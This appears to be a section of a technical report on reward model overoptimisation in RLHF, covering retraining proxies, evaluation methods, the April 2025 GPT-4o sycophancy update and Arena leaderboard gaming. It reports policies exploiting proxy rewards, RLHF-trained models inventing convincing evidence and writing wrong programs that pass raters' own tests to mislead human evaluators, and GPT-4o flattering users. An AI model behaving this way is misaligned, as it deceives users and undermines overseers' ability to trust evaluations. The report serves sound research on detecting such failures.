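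*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining in a simulated setting. Overoptimization usually decreased from one round to the next, but the gains became smaller. The formula also predicts shrinking gains. In the example, the second round adds 1.04 and the fifth adds 0.33. But the reward models improved as data accumulated, whereas the formula assumes a constant b.

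Starting each round from the initial policy was the most reliable choice, though it limited how far the policy could develop. Restarting this way also breaks the assumption that distances add up. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

### How many fresh labels are enough

Ye and Benton also tried retraining the proxy judge. The expert model graded responses from the initial policy with written feedback and a score, and the researchers fine-tuned the proxy on these assessments. They then trained the policy for a few hundred steps, had the expert grade the new responses, and repeated the process. The table shows how much of the gain from training directly with the expert each retraining schedule achieved.

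| Policy and task | Initial assessments | Added each round | Policy steps per round | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

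These gains are much larger than the 8% and 39% from early stopping. Some of the improvement probably comes from the initial assessments, so the results don't isolate the value of fresh ones. Direct training on the expert's scores took about three times as many expert judgments as the largest schedule for stories, and up to 20 times as many as the smaller schedules.

The written feedback was essential. The researchers trained another reward model to predict only the expert's scores, using as much data as in the first row of the table. Each update brought its scores back into line with the expert's, but the policy then overoptimized against it within 200 steps, so a developer would need to update such a model at least that often. A proxy that learned from the written feedback alone did as well as one that also saw the expert's scores.

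Updating only the proxy's instructions took fewer assessments but achieved less. Revised grading rubrics achieved up to 35% of the possible gain on stories with about 3,000 expert assessments, and performance barely improved after the first revision. They also achieved about 35% on the plans, slightly less than early stopping with the original instructions. Most of the assessments were used to check for overoptimization and choose between rubrics.

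The researchers ran each method only once or twice. The expert was a language model that both supplied the feedback and judged the results, so the experiments don't show whether human feedback would work as well.

### Updating without new labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to keep a reward model current without collecting new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the vectors the policy computes while processing a response. A small attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation, and the combined representation gets more weight as training goes on.

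After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a new preference pair. It then trains the attention layer and the output layer with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and a second loss that widens the gaps between scores. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which keeps the extra compute low.

The table shows win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on Reddit summaries. All the trained policies used RLOO.

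| Method | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Output layer updated, no hidden states | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

R2M also raised the length-adjusted chat win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the responses became slightly shorter. The unadjusted win rate fell to 26.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states, so the hidden states contained useful information.

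However, the preference labels in these updates come from the reward model's own scores. If the model overrates a response, that response can become the preferred example in the next pair, and the update reinforces the mistake. This may be why updating the output layer without hidden states made the summaries worse.

Some of R2M's improvement may also come from faster learning rather than more accurate rewards. The loss that widens score gaps raised the chat win rate to 35.7% even without the Bradley-Terry loss. Wider gaps increase reward variance, which speeds up training toward whatever the reward model scores highly. R2M's policies also moved further from the initial policy, so the method needs testing in longer runs, where errors have more time to build up.

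Because R2M adds new information only about the policy, it does not test the formula for retraining, which assumes that each round adds new information about quality.

### Costs and kinds of evidence

The methods differ widely in cost, and few of the tests included human judgments of the trained policies.

| Method | Main extra cost | Judge of the policy or its selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (Ye and Benton) | Regular expert checks | Stronger language model |
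| Worst-case regret (Wang and colleagues) | Little compute, but gold scores for tuning | Gold reward model |
| Ensemble (Coste and colleagues) | Training and running five reward models | Gold reward model |
| Length penalty (Chang and colleagues) | Almost none | Language-model judge |
| Mean and spread of reward (Fang and colleagues) | Two quality labels per response | Gold reward model |
| Bayesian reward model (Duan and colleagues) | A few extra parameters | Benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and two people |
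| Retraining (Ye and Benton) | Thousands of expert assessments | Stronger language model |
| R2M (Huang and colleagues) | A small attention layer | Mainly language-model judges |

Fresh labels would be by far the largest expense if people supplied them. If a human expert needed 10 minutes to assess a story, the 3,000 initial assessments in the smallest schedule would take 500 hours, and the 20,000 in the largest would take more than 3,300. An ensemble mostly needs compute, which is usually easier to buy than expert time. The audits in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* also need a trusted judge throughout training.

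The policy-training and best-of-n results for the ensembles of Coste's team, the regret method and the quantile scores of Fang's team were scored only by gold reward models, which may share errors with the proxies. The only human check in the table covers 50 prompts.

The strongest result for ensembles came from combining one with a small KL penalty. When resources are limited, a reasonable approach is to start with a light KL penalty and regular quality checks, then add an ensemble if its members disagree more as training continues. If quality falls while the members still agree, they probably share the error, and new labels from an independent source are more likely to help than a larger ensemble.

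## Measuring whether the task is really done better

Once a policy has trained on a score, a rise in that score is weak evidence that its responses have improved. In all four main runs of the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or next to the last checkpoint, so a developer who saw only that score would have trained to the end. But in the two runs with the weaker judge, the reference panel's score had peaked much earlier.

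Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones, so testing it on held-out examples reveals the problem. Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal overoptimization, because the proxy reward itself is flawed and the policy earns high reward on those prompts too. The developer needs a different measure, which helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training reward.

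### A second reward model

The cheapest substitute for human evaluation is a second reward model, trained on preference pairs that were not used to train the first. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this check in 2022. According to Lambert, they split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, then optimized a policy against one model and scored it with both. If the score from the model used for optimization rises faster than the other score, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to that model.

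As with ensembles, a second reward model does not reveal errors it shares with the first. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and so does each model's error, with half of the error variance shared and half independent. If quality and errors are normally distributed, selecting responses that score 4 points higher on the first model raises true quality by 2 points, the shared error by 1 and the first model's own error by 1. The second model's score rises by 3, so comparing the two scores reveals only 1 of the 2 points of false gain.

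Reward models trained on two halves of a single dataset probably share much of their error, since both halves come from the same labelers following the same instructions. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, for example, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama proxies on one pool of pairs. Comparing the proxies' scores could have revealed invented details in the Qwen policy's responses but would have missed sycophancy, which neither proxy penalized. Splitting the data also leaves fewer comparisons for the reward model used in training. A small extra set of labels, from different people with different instructions, would be a better check.

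### Gold rewards

A gold reward takes little time to compute, so researchers can check the policy often during training. Wang and colleagues scored the policy's responses to 500 prompts every 10 steps, or about 30,000 responses in a run of 600 steps. At two minutes per response, a person would need about 1,000 hours to score each run.

The two Skywork models behind this gold reward correlated at 0.925, but they belong to the same family and may have learned the same mistakes. The researchers therefore compared the gold reward with Claude Haiku 5.5 as well as the Gemma judges. Haiku agreed with the gold reward on 87.0% of the pairs for which Haiku reached a decision, but agreement could fall as training changes the responses.

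The choice of gold reward can also change a study's conclusion, as it did in experiments by Shang's team. Gold rewards are useful for comparing training methods under controlled conditions, but they can't establish that people would prefer the result. They also become less independent once a developer uses them to tune settings or choose checkpoints.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can compare responses without any preference training, and recent studies have measured how often its judgments agree with people's. In a survey for *Alignment Tampering* (2026), people chose the best and worst of four responses, and GPT-4.1 ranked the same four. It ranked people's favorite above their least favorite in 75% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Its first choice matched people's favorite in only 54%, compared with 25% for guessing. A perfect match is not a sensible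 target, because people also disagree with each other.

Expert grading against written criteria is somewhat more informative. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three judges, which each agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other. But an overall agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are too lenient or too strict. The table shows the share of all criteria on which each of three cheaper judges differed from the panel's majority.

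| Judge | Subject | Credit given wrongly | Credit refused wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Undeserved credit matters more here, because a policy that has learned to get it from one lenient judge may also get it from another.

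A judge is more trustworthy when it comes from a different model family than the policy, the reward model and any model that labeled the preference pairs, since models tend to give higher ratings to text from their own family.

The second precaution is to show the judge every pair of responses in both orders. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in 70% of close cases. If the new policy's response always comes first, it will appear to win 70% of close comparisons against an equally good rival. Averaging over both orders brings its win rate back to 50%.

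The third is to control for length and formatting. Lambert recalls a 2024 paper in which a model with 7 billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a result that did not hold up in real use. Such cases became common enough that AlpacaEval and another benchmark, WildBench, added corrections for length. A simple correction fits

log-odds of winning = a + b · (difference in length)

where a is the advantage that remains at equal length. Suppose a policy wins 62% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.49, and each of its responses is 20 tokens longer than its rival. If each extra token adds 0.02, length accounts for 0.40. The remaining 0.09 corresponds to a win rate of only 52%. The correction can be too harsh, because it also removes credit for length that the reader needed.

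### Human raters who cannot check the work

People make different mistakes from learned judges, but they can only reward what looks right to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF widens the gap between looking right and being right, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a Llama 2 policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed every official test.

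The researchers trained the question-answering policy with PPO against one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest official tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and raters' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

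The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge responses from before and after training. The raters had 3 minutes for an answer or 10 minutes for a program, and they earned more for correct judgments. Nobody told them which policy had written a response.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
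| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose in all three settings although correctness barely changed. Raters spent as much time on the trained policies' answers as on the initial policies', so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. The trained policies gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the raters' own tests. One of these programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The initial policy's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

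In a control experiment, the researchers trained on true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong responses rose far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original study's training setup had much worse flaws than ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could reward almost nothing except persuasive argument. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the prompts.

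They repeated the question-answering experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passage therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but not the original decline as the reward rose.

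Wen's team replied to Chandna and colleagues that it had limited the information deliberately, to imitate raters who lack the time to check. Many raters do lack the time, but the original paper doesn't mention the shortened passages or the missing text. The replication covered only one of the three settings and included no human raters, so nobody knows whether people would catch the 28% of answers that were still wrong.

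The original human results still show how ratings can fail. Most people take around 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, but the raters had three minutes. Researchers have not yet settled how often ordinary RLHF produces policies that exploit this lack of time.

Ratings can be unreliable even when a policy isn't misleading anyone. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between two texts and then secretly swapped their choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. Language-model judges weren't a dependable replacement, since they missed more than half of the swaps when Wu removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer can measure such problems by asking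 raters some questions twice, but according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major RLHF papers don't report how often raters agree.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several measures can fail together, as they did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its widely used ChatGPT assistant, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an example Lambert cites, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful."

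OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

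| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, such as mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. But that test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to the reward. A policy trained to earn immediate approval should do well on a test that measures it, so the test added little independent evidence. The experts' doubts were the only sign that came from a different kind of measurement.

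By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good.

All of this comes from OpenAI itself, which called its explanation an early assessment. The company published no experiment that removed only the new reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

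### Public leaderboards

Developers can select and train models to win votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. It still seems harder to exploit than a fixed benchmark, because visitors write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models. Arena turns the votes into scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417, second on the leaderboard. Lambert notes that the score belonged to an experimental version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The version Meta released ranked far lower when voters later compared it with other models.

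In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before that launch. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team argues that testing many variants and publishing only the best inflates scores. To measure the effect of chance, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

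Arena replies that the two copies' scores have overlapping margins of error, that any developer may test variants, and that scores keep changing as new votes arrive. It calculates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that further votes remove this advantage. Singh's team had simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differed.

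Much of the disagreement comes down to the number of votes. If all the variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of s, the best of n scores is too high by an average of

s · m(n)

where m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, about 2.0 for 27 draws and 2.25 for 50. The margins for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 such copies would gain roughly 21 points by luck. Arena's figure of 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5.

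Even 11 points can change a model's rank. In early September 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese outlet IT之家, listed the first-place model at 1507 points and the eighth at 1494. An extra 11 points would have lifted the eighth to a tie for second.

New votes remove luck from a score, but the score still benefits from choosing the variant that suits Arena's voters best. Arena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, which is true if the voters' tastes match those of the people who will use the model. The blogger Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address developers publishing only their best score. Arena has since promised that if a developer tests more than 10 variants at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

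Developers can also train on prompts from the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different share of Arena data. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, with responses scored by a language model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
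| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replies that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so these gains are weak evidence about the live leaderboard. Singh's team counters that ArenaHard and the leaderboard have a 98.6% correlation. But that correlation describes existing models, and training on Arena data could weaken it, just as optimization weakens the link between proxy reward and quality. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a great deal on similar prompts and not on a general test, but it is unclear how much the data would raise a live score.

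The incentive to please these voters has grown. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. The service gives developers detailed analysis based on users' feedback, and the more they tune their models to it, the less independent the public ranking becomes. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena has also added a ranking for behavior that ordinary votes can miss, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

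### An evaluation plan for one summarization run

Suppose a developer trains a policy for 600 steps to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, as in the wedding example. Before training, the developer sets aside three groups of 300 posts that neither the policy nor any reward model has seen. The first is for monitoring, the second for choosing a checkpoint and the third for the final result. The developer also writes down the rule for choosing the checkpoint, so that they can't change it after a disappointing result.

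Every 100 steps, the policy summarizes the monitoring posts. The developer logs the proxy reward, the KL divergence, the average length, and the score from a second reward model with a different base and different labelers. A judge model from an unrelated family compares each summary with the initial policy's, in both orders and with a correction for length. The judge also checks every claim in the summary against the post. Simple programs measure how much text the summaries copy and how many begin the same way, which pairwise judging misses. Someone who hasn't seen the scores reads 20 summaries and notes anything odd.

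The log might look like this, with invented numbers. Rewards are in standard deviations above the initial policy's average.

| Step | Proxy reward | Second reward model | KL (nats) | Length (tokens) | Summaries with an unsupported claim | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 14% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 38 | 12% | 57% |
| 200 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 40 | 11% | 62% |
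| 300 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8 | 41 | 12% | 64% |
| 400 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 12 | 44 | 17% | 63% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 17 | 46 | 23% | 58% |
| 600 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 23 | 47 | 29% | 52% |

The proxy reward is highest at step 600, but every other measure of quality is best at an earlier checkpoint. When the second reward model is used in place of a gold reward, the capture index rises from 0.27 at step 200 to 0.60 at step 600.

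The judge only narrows the choice of checkpoint, here to steps 200, 300 and 400. Human raters make the decision, because a Reddit post is short enough for them to check. They read the whole post without a time limit and list the points a summary needs before they see any summaries. They then mark unsupported claims and choose between the checkpoint's summary and the initial policy's. In some pairs, the developer has inserted a false claim into one summary. If raters often miss these claims, their preferences are not yet good evidence.

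With 300 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. Ye and Benton used about 100 expert scores for each of their regular checks. A win rate based on 100 comparisons would have a standard error of 5 points, which is small enough to notice a collapse but too large to separate close checkpoints. If the raters' win rates were 60% at step 200, 61% at step 300 and 55% at step 400, a sensible rule would be to take the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best, which is step 200. It is about as good as step 300 and has moved less from the initial policy.

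The winning checkpoint's score is probably a little too high, for the same reason that the score of the best of several Arena variants is. The developer therefore reports the win rate that new raters give it on the third group of posts. If two people judge each pair and take four minutes, choosing among three checkpoints takes 120 hours and the final test takes 40.

Some combinations of results point to particular kinds of exploitation.

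| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises while the second reward model levels off | The policy exploits errors specific to the training reward | Read the summaries on which the two scores differ most |
| Both reward models rise while human preference doesn't | The reward models share a bias | Collect new labels from an independent source |
| The win rate rises only before the length correction | Padding | Compare summaries of equal length |
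| Quick ratings improve while unsupported claims increase | The summaries are more convincing but less accurate | Give raters more time and have them check each claim |
| One benchmark improves while unrelated ones fall | Training has targeted that benchmark | Test on new prompts from actual users |
| The scores look good but careful readers object | No test covers the fault | Write a test for it before release |

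A developer who changes the reward and trains again needs a new set of posts to evaluate the next run. The posts used to choose a checkpoint are no longer independent evidence, because the results on them have already influenced the design.
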